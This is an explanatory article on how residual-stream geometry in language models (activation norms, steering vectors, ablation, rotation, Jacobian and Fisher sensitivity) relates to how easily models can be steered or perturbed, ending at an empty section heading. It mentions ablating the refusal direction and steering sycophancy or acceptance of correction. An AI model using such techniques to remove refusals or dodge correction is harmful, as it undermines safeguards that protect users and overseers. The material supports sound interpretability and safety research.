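# How the geometry of residual-stream activations relates to a language model's vulnerability to steering and perturbation

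## What is the residual stream, and how do researchers intervene on it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Between layers, the model's intermediate results at each token position form a vector of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can change these numbers partway through a computation, which may change the output. A small edit sometimes changes the topic or tone of an answer, while a much larger one sometimes has almost no effect or turns the text into gibberish. An edit's effect depends partly on geometry, including the vector's length and direction and the number of dimensions used to represent a behaviour.

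### From tokens to vectors

Each token in a language model's vocabulary has its own vector, called an embedding. The model looks up the embedding of each input token, and the residual stream at that token's position starts out as this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

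Each layer makes two additions. The attention part moves information between positions: several units called heads work in parallel, and each takes information from the streams of the current and earlier tokens and adds a transformed version to the stream of the current one. This is how the vector at the word "it" can come to carry information about the noun that "it" stands for. The feedforward part (also called the MLP) then treats each position separately. It passes the vector through a wide bank of simple nonlinear units, the neurons, and adds the result back. Writing x for the stream at one position, and leaving out the other positions that attention draws on, one layer does this:

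x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(Norm(x))

After the last layer, the model scores each vocabulary token by taking the dot product of x with that token's stored vector, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Another function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) examined eighteen models and found that the part of the stream closest to this readout has fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts that call for a one-token answer. The thousands of other dimensions contribute little directly to the next token, but disturbing them still disrupted generation.

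### Length, direction and normalisation

An activation, x, is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position. Its norm, ‖x‖, is its length, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing x by its norm gives a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their norms, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding a given set of vectors. A single vector gives a line, and two that point along different lines give a plane.

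The "Norm" in the layer equations is a different thing from the norm of a vector, though the two have a lot to do with each other. It stands for normalisation, a rescaling that happens each time a layer takes its input from the stream. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, give the version that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use, called RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

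Here d is the number of entries, g holds one learned scaling factor per entry, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. With two dimensions and every entry of g set to 1, the activations (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13), so the layer receives the same input in both cases. Vu and Nguyen conclude from this that direction, not magnitude, is the core unit of representation.

An activation's length still matters despite normalisation. Normalisation discards the length of the copy that goes into the layer, but the layer adds its output to the original, which still has its full length. An output of (0, 5) turns an activation of (5, 0) by 45 degrees, but it turns one of (50, 0) by less than 6. The same arithmetic applies to a vector that a researcher adds, and activations differ greatly in length. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Vu and Nguyen found norms that grow steeply from layer to layer.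 An addition that has a large effect in an early layer may therefore have little effect in a late one. A fairer measure of its size is the relative dose, the length of the added vector divided by the norm of the activation that receives it. Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their analysis because, apart from a variable scaling factor, one can fold it into the neighbouring weights. That factor matters a good deal when measuring how hard a model is to disturb.

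### Why a direction might stand for a concept

Researchers' working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that many concepts, such as "the text is in French", each correspond to a direction in the residual stream. Editing activations would be impractical if each concept were instead scattered through the stream in a tangled way. The hypothesis goes back to the finding that, in word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

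Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that people had been using the phrase for three claims:

- *Subspace:* the differences between matched pairs ("queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man") all lie along one line.
- *Measurement:* a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the entries of the vector, recovers the value of the concept.
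- *Intervention:* adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated ones alone.

They proved that, under certain assumptions, the three fit together if one chooses the right inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. Training gives no reason to prefer the ordinary inner product, because one can stretch the space of final activations, compensate in the token vectors, and get identical predictions with different cosine similarities. This is a reason for some caution when interpreting angles.

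Their experiments used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 27 concepts, including gender, plural, capitalisation and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between matched words lined up with a common direction far better than differences between random words did. They also intervened on the fragment "Long live the". As they added more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the top prediction for the next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

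This theory covers the final layer, but most steering takes place in the middle of the model. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that experiments keep finding the clearest linear structure in intermediate layers, and that nobody has a settled explanation for the mismatch. They also collect counterexamples to the hypothesis. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle, and several models arrange the numbers for two-digit addition on a spiral. Whether a concept appears linear also depends heavily on how it is defined. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear probe for "black or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while one for "my stone or yours" reached 99%.

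Not all concepts are represented as directions, but the weaker claim that some are is nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues want every such claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset, which seems right. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Lee and colleagues also distinguish whether information is present in an activation from whether the model uses it, which matters a good deal for steering. A probe can settle only whether the information is present, so researchers test whether the model uses it by changing the activation and observing the output.

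### More concepts than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and models seem to need far more. Elhage and colleagues point out that one feedforward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have added their output to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) summarises the proposed solution, superposition, in which networks give concepts directions that are almost at right angles and tolerate some interference.

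High-dimensional space makes this cheap. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in size, positive or negative. (This also means that near-right angles between concept directions prove very little, an objection that Lee and colleagues relay against some of the evidence for the hypothesis.)

Concepts whose directions overlap can still be read separately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that stores a concept from the probe that reads it. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.25) does the reverse. When there are more concepts than dimensions, probes can't separate all of them perfectly, and reading works well only while few concepts are active at once.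 Adding a large vector along one concept's direction then slightly changes the readings of many other concepts' probes, which is one plausible way steering causes unintended effects.

### Building a steering vector

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to push it towards a chosen behaviour. Subramani and colleagues (2022) found such vectors by gradient descent, which they had to repeat for each new vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, used subtraction instead. They ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, recorded the activations at one layer, and took the difference. They then multiplied this difference by a coefficient and added it to the activations near the start of a new prompt. The model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Adding a wedding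 vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

Zou and colleagues followed in the same year with a wider set of techniques for finding and editing concepts such as honesty, under the name representation engineering. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, then gave the method the form that most later work uses. A single pair of prompts differs in many accidental ways, so they averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, one letter for the behaviour they wanted and one for its opposite. With x⁺ and x⁻ for the activations at the answer letter, and n for the number of pairs, the steering vector is

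v = (1/n) Σ (x⁺ − x⁻)

Here is the calculation with invented numbers, in a model whose stream has only two dimensions.

| Pair | x⁺ | x⁻ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | (4, 3) |
| 2 | (4, 6) | (2, 1) | (2, 5) |
| 3 | (3, 5) | (0, 1) | (3, 4) |

The mean difference is v = (3, 4). Its norm is 5, so the unit vector in the same direction is v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The three pairs give somewhat different directions, and averaging reduces the effect of those differences.

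Papers differ in which vector they multiply. Turner et al. and Panickssery et al. scale the raw difference, so a multiplier of 1 here adds a vector of length 5. Others scale the unit vector, so the same edit has a steering strength, α, of 5. Comparing strengths across papers requires checking which convention each one uses.

### Addition, ablation and rotation

Given a direction v̂, there are three basic things to do with it.

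Addition moves every activation by the same amount: x′ = x + αv̂. A negative α pushes the other way.

Directional ablation removes the component of the activation x along the unit vector v̂: x′ = x − (v̂·x)v̂. It has no strength parameter. Its best-known use is on the refusal direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers.

Rotation turns x and keeps its length. It needs a plane, and so a second unit vector ŵ at right angles to v̂. If r is the length of the part of x that lies in the plane, turning that part to an angle θ from v̂ gives

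x′ = x − (v̂·x)v̂ − (ŵ·x)ŵ + r(cos θ v̂ + sin θ ŵ)

Applied to the activation x = (10, 0), with v̂ from the example and ŵ = (0.8, −0.6), the three edits give the following.

| Edit | Result | Norm | Angle to v̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 0) | 10 | 53° |
| Addition, α = 5 (relative dose 0.5) | (13, 4) | 13.6 | 36° |
| Directional ablation | (6.4, −4.8) | 8 | 90° |
| Rotation to θ = 36° | (9.6, 2.9) | 10 | 36° |

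Addition and rotation produce the same angle in this example, so after normalisation the next layer receives the same input from both. Vu and Nguyen use this to argue that addition and ablation are both special cases of rotation, with ablation always rotating the vector to 90 degrees. The equivalence holds only if the norm is kept fixed. Otherwise, the stream has a length of 13.6 after addition and 10 after rotation, and each later update turns the longer vector less.

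### Who can intervene

Someone who only types into a chat window cannot make these interventions. Turner and colleagues note that the software has to expose the activations at the chosen layer, and that commercial interfaces generally do not. The people who can intervene are the company that runs the model and anyone who has downloaded or stolen its weights. Computing a steering vector can be quick. Panickssery and colleagues did it for a 7-billion-parameter model in under five minutes on one graphics processor. Anyone with the weights could also retrain the model, so activation editing is faster but doesn't let them do anything they couldn't do before. Because researchers need the same access, nearly all the evidence comes from models with public weights, mostly of 70 billion parameters or fewer.

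### What "vulnerable" can mean

The word covers at least three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Researchers can test sensitivity to random perturbation by adding a vector of a given length in a random direction and checking whether the output changes. This gives some indication of how fragile the computation is in general, but little of how vulnerable it is to deliberate attack. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 10 typically moves an activation by only about 0.16 along any one direction chosen in advance, while a steering vector of the same length moves it by the full 10 along its own direction.

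Steerability is how far a steering vector shifts a behaviour in the intended direction per unit of strength. It varies between behaviours within one model. Panickssery and colleagues added steering vectors at layer 13 of Llama 2 13B Chat, with a multiplier of 1. The vector for accepting correction by humans raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. The vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was meant to raise the sycophancy score but slightly lowered it, from 0.63 to 0.60.

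Steering can also cause collateral damage, a loss of fluency, ability or safety that accompanies the intended effect. The amount researchers find depends on what they test. Panickssery and colleagues saw little change on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but larger multipliers visibly degraded the model's free-form answers. Turner and colleagues found that their wedding vector had almost no effect on factual recall in GPT-2-XL. When they steered Meta's OPT model to continue positive film reviews negatively, the success rate rose from about 18% to 43%, and their measure of disfluency (how improbable the text was under another language model) rose from 9 to 24.

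## How is a model's sensitivity to changed activations measured?

Researchers measure sensitivity by comparing a run of the model with changed activations to an unchanged run. The comparison is harder to interpret than to make, because the effect depends heavily on the direction of the change, so every measurement depends on which directions the researchers choose.

### A perturbation experiment, step by step

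In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) ran a typical version of this measurement on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model whose activations have 768 entries.

1. They chose a layer and the token positions: the residual stream entering layer 6, at every position in about 2 million tokens of web text.
2. They chose a direction, a unit vector d.
3. They replaced the activation x with x + αd and raised α from 0 to 101. For scale, two activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average.
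4. For each α, they recorded how far the stream had moved by layer 11 and how much the probabilities for the next token had changed, then averaged over all the tokens.

The usual measure of a change in probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If pᵢ is the probability of token i in the unchanged run and p′ᵢ its probability in the changed one, then

KL(p‖p′) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p′ᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and large when the change makes formerly likely tokens unlikely. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a shift to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a KL divergence of 0.037, and a shift to 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.37.

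A flat stretch in a KL divergence curve is only weak evidence that the model corrected the change. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that KL divergence jumps like a step even when the researcher moves the last activation before the readout in a straight line, where no layers remain that could correct the change. Measuring distance in a late layer avoids this problem, but it also counts movement that doesn't affect the model's output.

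In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations instead of adding to them. They rotated the layer 2 activation at the last token of short prompts and recorded how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. They scored each direction by the angle at which this distance first crossed a threshold. They first used one threshold for all directions, but some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost at once. Under KL divergence, the most responsive direction was up to 70 times as sensitive as the least. They therefore set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, so angles from different pairs can't be compared directly.

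### Why the baseline decides the result

To show that a direction is special, researchers need to compare it with an ordinary one. Synthetic activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, are a better match than isotropic random vectors, which are equally likely to point anywhere. (The covariance records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.) Real activations vary a lot along a few directions, but most of an isotropic vector's length lies along directions in which they hardly vary. Researchers can also use real activations from other texts for the comparison.

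Turning these into directions requires a subtraction. An earlier baseline, which Heimersheim had helped devise, subtracted the original activation x from another activation x′. The resulting direction, x′ − x, contains −x, so moving along it also removes part of the original. For example, if x = (10, 0) and x′ = (0, 10), moving 10 units from x towards x′ gives (2.9, 7.1), which is 67 degrees from x. Moving 10 units at right angles to x gives (10, 10), which is only 45 degrees from x. Lee and Heimersheim removed the problem by using the difference between two other activations, which they called a mixture.

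| Direction | Built from | Average effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Random numbers | Smallest |
| Covariance-matched mixture | Two synthetic activations | Larger |
| Real mixture | Two real activations | About the same as the covariance-matched mixture |
| Towards a synthetic activation | One synthetic activation, minus the original | Larger than either mixture |
| Towards a real activation | One real activation, minus the original | Largest |

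A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Wes Gurnee had found that replacing an activation with its rebuilt version changed GPT-2's predictions far more than an isotropic random change of equal length. Researchers were puzzled and called the errors pathological. With covariance-matched mixtures as the baseline, most of the excess disappeared, though how much varied by layer. The dictionary directions all had more effect than isotropic noise, but whether they had more effect than a covariance-matched mixture depended on which autoencoder they came from. These results are averages, and Lee and Heimersheim note that the pattern was less clear in individual curves.

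Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used what is probably the strictest control for steering vectors, an average of 30 differences between randomly paired activations. This average is constructed like a contrastive steering vector, except that the differences share no concept.

Turner and colleagues ran a simpler control in 2023, in which they added random vectors, about as long as their steering vectors, to the activations. In GPT-2-XL, a random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than their "anger" vector did. They saw the whole experiment as evidence that the model somewhat resists random perturbation, but this result hardly supports that. It better supports measuring how much an output changes separately from how far it moves towards a chosen behaviour.

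### Sensitivity to very small changes

For small changes, one formula covers every direction. The model gives each vocabulary token a score, called a logit, and token i has probability pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), where z is the vector of logits. Adding a small vector δ to an activation changes the logits by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each logit changes with each entry of the activation.

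Now define A(z) = ln Σ exp(zⱼ), which makes ln pᵢ = zᵢ − A(z). Putting this into the definition of KL divergence, for a logit change Δ, gives

KL = A(z + Δ) − A(z) − pᵀΔ

The slope of A is p itself, so when one expands A(z + Δ) around z, the terms proportional to Δ cancel. What remains, to second order, is ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the matrix of second derivatives of A, known as the Fisher information matrix. Substituting Jδ for Δ gives

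KL ≈ ½ δᵀJᵀFJδ

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) proves an equivalent statement and calls the matrix G = JᵀFJ the pullback Fisher metric, because it carries a measure of distance between outputs back to an earlier layer.

Doubling a small perturbation therefore quadruples the KL divergence, so every curve of KL divergence against perturbation size starts out flat, whatever the layers do. Sensitivity also depends on how certain the model already is. With two possible tokens, the diagonal entries of F are p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and 0.001 when one has a probability of 0.999. The same small shift in logits then produces a KL divergence about 250 times smaller, so text full of predictable tokens makes a model look robust.

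### What random noise misses

The matrix G has a set of directions at right angles to one another, its eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that gives the sensitivity along it. Imagine a model with 4,096 dimensions in which one eigenvalue is 1 and the other 4,095 are 0.001. A unit change along the most sensitive direction gives a KL divergence of ½ × 1 = 0.5. For a random unit vector, the expected value is half the average eigenvalue:

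½ × (1 + 4,095 × 0.001) / 4,096 ≈ 0.0006

The sensitive direction has about 800 times the effect of a typical random vector of the same length. To match it, the random vector would have to be about 28 times as long. Sampling more random vectors doesn't help much, because the chance that any one of them has a cosine similarity of even 0.1 with the sensitive direction is less than one in a billion.

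A second model whose eigenvalues are all 0.00124 would get the same average score under random noise, yet its worst direction would be 800 times less sensitive than the first model's. Random noise estimates the average eigenvalue, while somebody choosing a direction deliberately can pick the one with the largest eigenvalue. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), for example, defines sensitivity as the average change in the logits over ten perturbations in random directions, each with 1% of the activation's norm. This is a reasonable measure of how much a layer amplifies noise, but it can't support a claim that the layer is robust to steering.

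The largest eigenvalue belongs to the direction that changes the next-token probabilities most. That change may only swap one synonym for another, so the eigenvalue doesn't measure how dangerous the change is.

The formula also becomes inaccurate for larger changes. With token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it predicts a KL divergence of 0.41 whether the more likely token's logit rises or falls by 3. The true values are 0.20 for the rise and 0.77 for the fall. Steering usually makes large changes, so G is a poor guide to how much damage a given steering strength will do, though it may still be a good guide to direction. In a small synthetic model, Wang and colleagues took steps that were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the range in which they could guarantee the formula's accuracy. The direction they calculated from G still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the one that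 truly minimised the KL divergence.

Measurements on real models also depart from the quadratic formula when directions are mixed. If a model is equally sensitive along two perpendicular directions, then in the simplest quadratic case an even mixture of the two should need the same size of push as either alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that mixtures of two concept directions, such as wealth and gender, needed a slightly larger push. The exponent that best fitted their data was about 2.3, compared with 2 in a quadratic formula. This works out at only about 5% more push for an even mixture, but the effect held in six models from different developers, and random directions gave an exponent of about 2. A quadratic form also has at most as many special directions as the stream has dimensions, so it can't account for a model that treats more concept directions than that as special.

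### Jacobians of trained models

To measure how unevenly real models respond to changes in different directions, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives a matrix that describes how a small change at an early layer affects the end of the stream. The matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks changes along a set of perpendicular directions. They counted how many directions matter using the effective rank, which is calculated by squaring the singular values, rescaling them to sum to 1, and taking the exponential of their entropy. If seven singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 7. If a single value dominates, it is about 1.

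The effective rank was about 436 for the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B alone and 6.7 for the whole stack of 32 layers, out of 4,096 dimensions. The whole-stack figure was 5.9 for Gemma and about 42 for OLMo. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a bottleneck that only about seven of Llama's input directions get through. That slightly overstates the result, because effective rank measures how concentrated the effect is, and the remaining directions still have some effect.

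The bottleneck comes from training. With OLMo's published random starting weights, the effective rank of the whole stack was about 326. After training it was 42, a drop of about eightfold. That could be an underestimate, because the calculation kept only 512 directions and the untrained model may well have used more. The paper describes the drop as two orders of magnitude, but that is true only when 42 is compared with the figure for a single untrained layer.

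Part of the mechanism is non-normality, which means that a matrix's eigenvectors are not at right angles. A non-normal matrix can stretch some vectors far more than its eigenvalues indicate. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has 0.5 as both eigenvalues. It halves (1, 0) but turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of each layer's Jacobian and kept its eigenvalues, Llama's effective rank rose from about 7 to 45. Doubling the non-normal part instead lowered the effective rank to 2.5. Replacing that part with random numbers of the same overall size raised the effective rank to 216, so the bottleneck depends on the particular structure that training produced.

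These numbers may not carry over directly to steering, because the Jacobians ignore attention to earlier tokens and stop at the final residual stream, before the readout. Wang and colleagues measured G itself, in context and with the output probabilities included. In GPT-2 Small, where they could compute it exactly, the median effective rank was 18 of 768 dimensions at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B it was between 3 and 6 of 4,096. Their approximation for the two larger models kept only 50 directions, which limited the effective rank to at most 50, but the measured values were far below that limit. Both studies suggest that the invented example, with its one sensitive direction, isn't far from how models of this size behave.

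### Using the metric to steer

If a few directions account for most of the change in the output, a steering vector should avoid them where it can. Wang and colleagues turned this into a method, FishBack. Let c be the direction in which a concept's score rises fastest at the current activation. They look for the δ that raises the score by a chosen amount ρ, so that cᵀδ = ρ, at the smallest cost ½δᵀGδ. If G is invertible, the answer is

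δ = ρ G⁻¹c / (cᵀG⁻¹c)

In a two-dimensional example, let G have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, with c = (1, 1) and ρ = 1. Ordinary steering moves along c, with δ = (0.5, 0.5) and collateral damage of 0.126. The formula gives δ = (0.01, 0.99) and collateral damage of 0.005, about 25 times less for the same gain in the concept. The less damaging vector is also the longer one, so length is a poor proxy for collateral damage. Cosine similarity can also mislead, because two steering vectors may point in quite different directions and still have nearly the same effect if they differ only where G is close to zero.

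In practice G is close to singular, so the method adds a small constant to its diagonal before inverting it. The method also forces a fixed share of each step to lie along c, because the formula's exact solution sometimes makes too little progress. The applied vectors are therefore a compromise between that solution and ordinary steering.

Wang and colleagues tested FishBack on three verb changes (run to runs, running or ran). They adjusted each steering method to give the target verb forms the same probability, then measured the KL divergence over all the other tokens. This divergence was higher for the averaged-difference method of Panickssery and colleagues than for FishBack, by a median factor of 1.4 in GPT-2 Small, 2.2 in Llama-3-8B and 1.8 in Qwen3-8B. FishBack had the lower divergence in about 70% of the comparisons across inputs. At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models,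 three-quarters of the way through, FishBack was significantly better in only 3 of 36 comparisons.

The comparison excludes cases where either method failed to reach its target, and the averaged-difference vectors failed about 40% of the time in Llama's early and middle layers. Verb endings are also an easy case, since a single token is enough to tell whether the steering worked. Honesty and refusal can't be judged as clearly from one token, and the experiments don't establish that the advantage extends to them.

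### Scoring a steering vector

Panickssery and colleagues measured the effect of steering by the change in the probability of the multiple-choice answer that matches the intended behaviour, which is the measure that takes the least compute. Many papers instead use the difference between the logits of the two answers, because the same change in logits moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Raising the difference by 1 moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but one of 0.95 only to 0.98.

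*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the logit difference and takes its steerability score from earlier work by Tan and colleagues. The paper applies the vector at several strengths and fits a straight line to the average logit difference at each strength. The slope of that line is the steerability. For example, averages of −0.6, 0.2 and 0.8 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1 give a slope of 0.7. The slope can miss effects that don't change steadily with strength. Averages of 0.2, 2.0 and 0.2 at strengths of 0, 1 and 2 give a slope of zero, even though the vector works well at a strength of 1.

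Averages over inputs have a similar problem. A mean gain of 1 could come from every input gaining 1, or from half gaining 3 and half losing 1. The same work therefore also reports the fraction of "anti-steerable" inputs, which the vector pushes the wrong way. This fraction probably matters more than the mean to anyone relying on steering as a safeguard.

Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, is the standard measure of fluency. A perplexity of 3 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among three equally likely tokens. Vu and Nguyen tracked perplexity while rotating activations through different angles, and used the average jump between neighbouring angles to measure how sensitive it was to the angle. Perplexity stayed low and steady when they rotated in their chosen plane, but fluctuated more in the plane containing the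 activation and the concept direction, where the model often produced gibberish.

Bad text can still have low perplexity, since one phrase repeated forever is very predictable. *Selective Steering* (2026) measures perplexity, counts repeated four-token sequences, and checks that the answer stays in one language.

A drop in benchmark accuracy measures how much ability a model loses when it is steered. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests steered models on the intended behaviour and on general benchmarks, using separate questions for each, and reports the change in accuracy on both. But all the questions are multiple choice, so a steering vector that passes such a benchmark may still have damaged the model's longer answers.

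## Does a larger activation norm protect a model?

A steering vector of fixed length rotates a long activation less than a short one, so a large norm offers some protection. But the protection is easy to get around, because anyone who can add a vector to an activation can also measure that activation and add a longer vector.

### How far an added vector turns an activation

Suppose the unit steering vector v̂ is at right angles to the activation x. Then x and αv̂ are the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the steered activation is the long side. It makes an angle θ with the original activation, where

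tan θ = α / ‖x‖

Steering with strength α = 10 turns an activation of norm 20 by about 27 degrees and one of norm 200 by about 3 degrees. The relative dose is the steering strength divided by the activation's norm, α / ‖x‖. Because normalisation discards length, this dose alone determines how far the next layer's input turns. Doses of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 turn it by about 6, 27, 45 and 63 degrees.

If x and v̂ are at some other angle φ, the formula becomes

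tan θ = α sin φ / (‖x‖ + α cos φ)

With α = 10 and a norm of 20, the activation turns by 19 degrees if it points partly towards v̂ (φ = 60°) and by 30 degrees if it points partly away (φ = 120°). The simpler formula is usually close enough, because two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

A raw steering strength therefore means little without the activation norm. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) computed steering vectors for concepts such as "Paris" in Qwen3 models of several sizes. The raw vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 times the activation norm, with no clear relation to model size. Adding the vector with a multiplier of 1 would turn an activation perpendicular to it by about 7 degrees in one model and 15 in another.

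### Which activations are long

Activation norms tend to grow with depth. Researchers noticed in 2023 that in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the stack. The norm is almost five times as large at layer 41 as at layer 5, so a vector that turns an activation by 27 degrees at layer 5 turns one by only about 6 degrees at layer 41. One proposed explanation is that layers, which receive only a normalised copy of the stream, can't easily cancel what earlier layers wrote but can outweigh it by writing something larger. The growth isn't universal, and in some models the norm falls again in the last layers.

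In newer models, the norm can grow much more steeply from layer to layer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives norms of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model. In the vision-language model behind *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), the average norm ranges from about 244 to 391 over three layers.

The first token of a text often has a far larger activation norm than the rest. Sun and colleagues (2024) attributed this to what they called massive activations. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they found that a few entries of the vector take extreme and nearly constant values, always in the same dimensions and mostly at the first token or at delimiters. Sun and colleagues also found that these values don't form if the architecture includes explicit bias parameters for attention, which suggests that models use them as a substitute for such parameters.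 The same tokens are usually attention sinks, meaning that later tokens attend strongly to them although they carry little meaning.

Later work traced how these values arise. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few early feedforward blocks strongly amplify any token that lines up with a particular trigger direction, and the residual stream carries the result forward. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the values stay about the same size through the middle layers, where nothing adds to them. Normalisation then turns these activations into nearly the same vector, whichever token they came from.

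These tokens can distort any calculation of relative dose. If 99 tokens have a norm of 20 and one sink has a norm of 2,000, the average norm is about 40, so a researcher who wants a dose of 0.5 adds a vector of length 20. The ordinary tokens then receive a dose of 1 and turn by 45 degrees instead of 27, while the sink turns by about half a degree. Scaling the vector to each token's own norm gives the ordinary tokens the intended dose but adds a vector of length 1,000 to the sink, which could disrupt every attention head that relies on it. Leaving sinks out of both the average and the intervention seems safer. Norms vary less among other tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found that norms within one layer typically vary by 10–15% in the intermediate layers of Llama and Qwen models, but by far more in Gemma.

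### A large norm also weakens later layers

Most current models are pre-norm transformers, which normalise each layer's input but not the residual stream to which the layer adds its output. Scaling up an activation therefore leaves the next layer's update unchanged but makes that update smaller relative to the activation. So a large norm weakens the effect of the model's own later corrections as well as that of the steering vector.

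At equal dose (the steering vector's length divided by the activation's norm), a larger activation norm makes an intervention harder for the rest of the model to undo. Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector of length 10 to an activation of norm 20, and the next layer writes −5 along the same direction, cancelling half of the steering vector. If the researcher multiplies both the activation and the steering vector by 10, the dose is still 0.5 and the next layer still writes −5, but that now cancels only 5% of the steering vector.

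This reasoning applies when someone lengthens an activation in a finished model, but models whose activations are naturally long also tend to write longer updates. If we multiply a model's embeddings and everything its layers write by 10, every activation becomes ten times longer, but every normalised input stays the same, and the last normalisation removes the factor before the readout. The new model computes the same probabilities as the old one, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero. A steering vector of length 100 now has the same effect as one of length 10 had before, so a model isn't safer just because its activations are large.

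The scale of activations does differ greatly between model families. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, built steering vectors from lists of positive and negative words. The largest vector norms were over 10,000 in Gemma-3-4B, about 1,150 in Qwen3-4B and under 25 in Llama-3.2-3B. The paper describes this as a difference of three orders of magnitude, but these figures establish only a factor of at least 400. They are also norms of steering vectors, so they are only indirect evidence of the size of the activations.

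Laurent and colleagues think that scale explains when steering breaks a model. In Gemma, their multilingual vector had a length of about 5,000 and the Javanese one only about 2,000, and they argue that the longer vector overwhelms the small region that Javanese occupies. Their other results make this hard to accept as a general explanation. With the English vector, output became incoherent most widely in Qwen and Llama, the two models with the shorter vectors. They also injected only selected entries of each vector, which cut its length to about 500 at most in Gemma and under 2.5 in Llama. Scale doesn't predict success either. Steering English text with the multilingual vector worked 94% of the time in Gemma, 66% in Llama and 45% in Qwen, although Qwen's vectors are much longer than Llama's. Testing the explanation properly would require comparing the length of each injected vector with the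 norms of the activations it was added to.

### What happens as the strength increases

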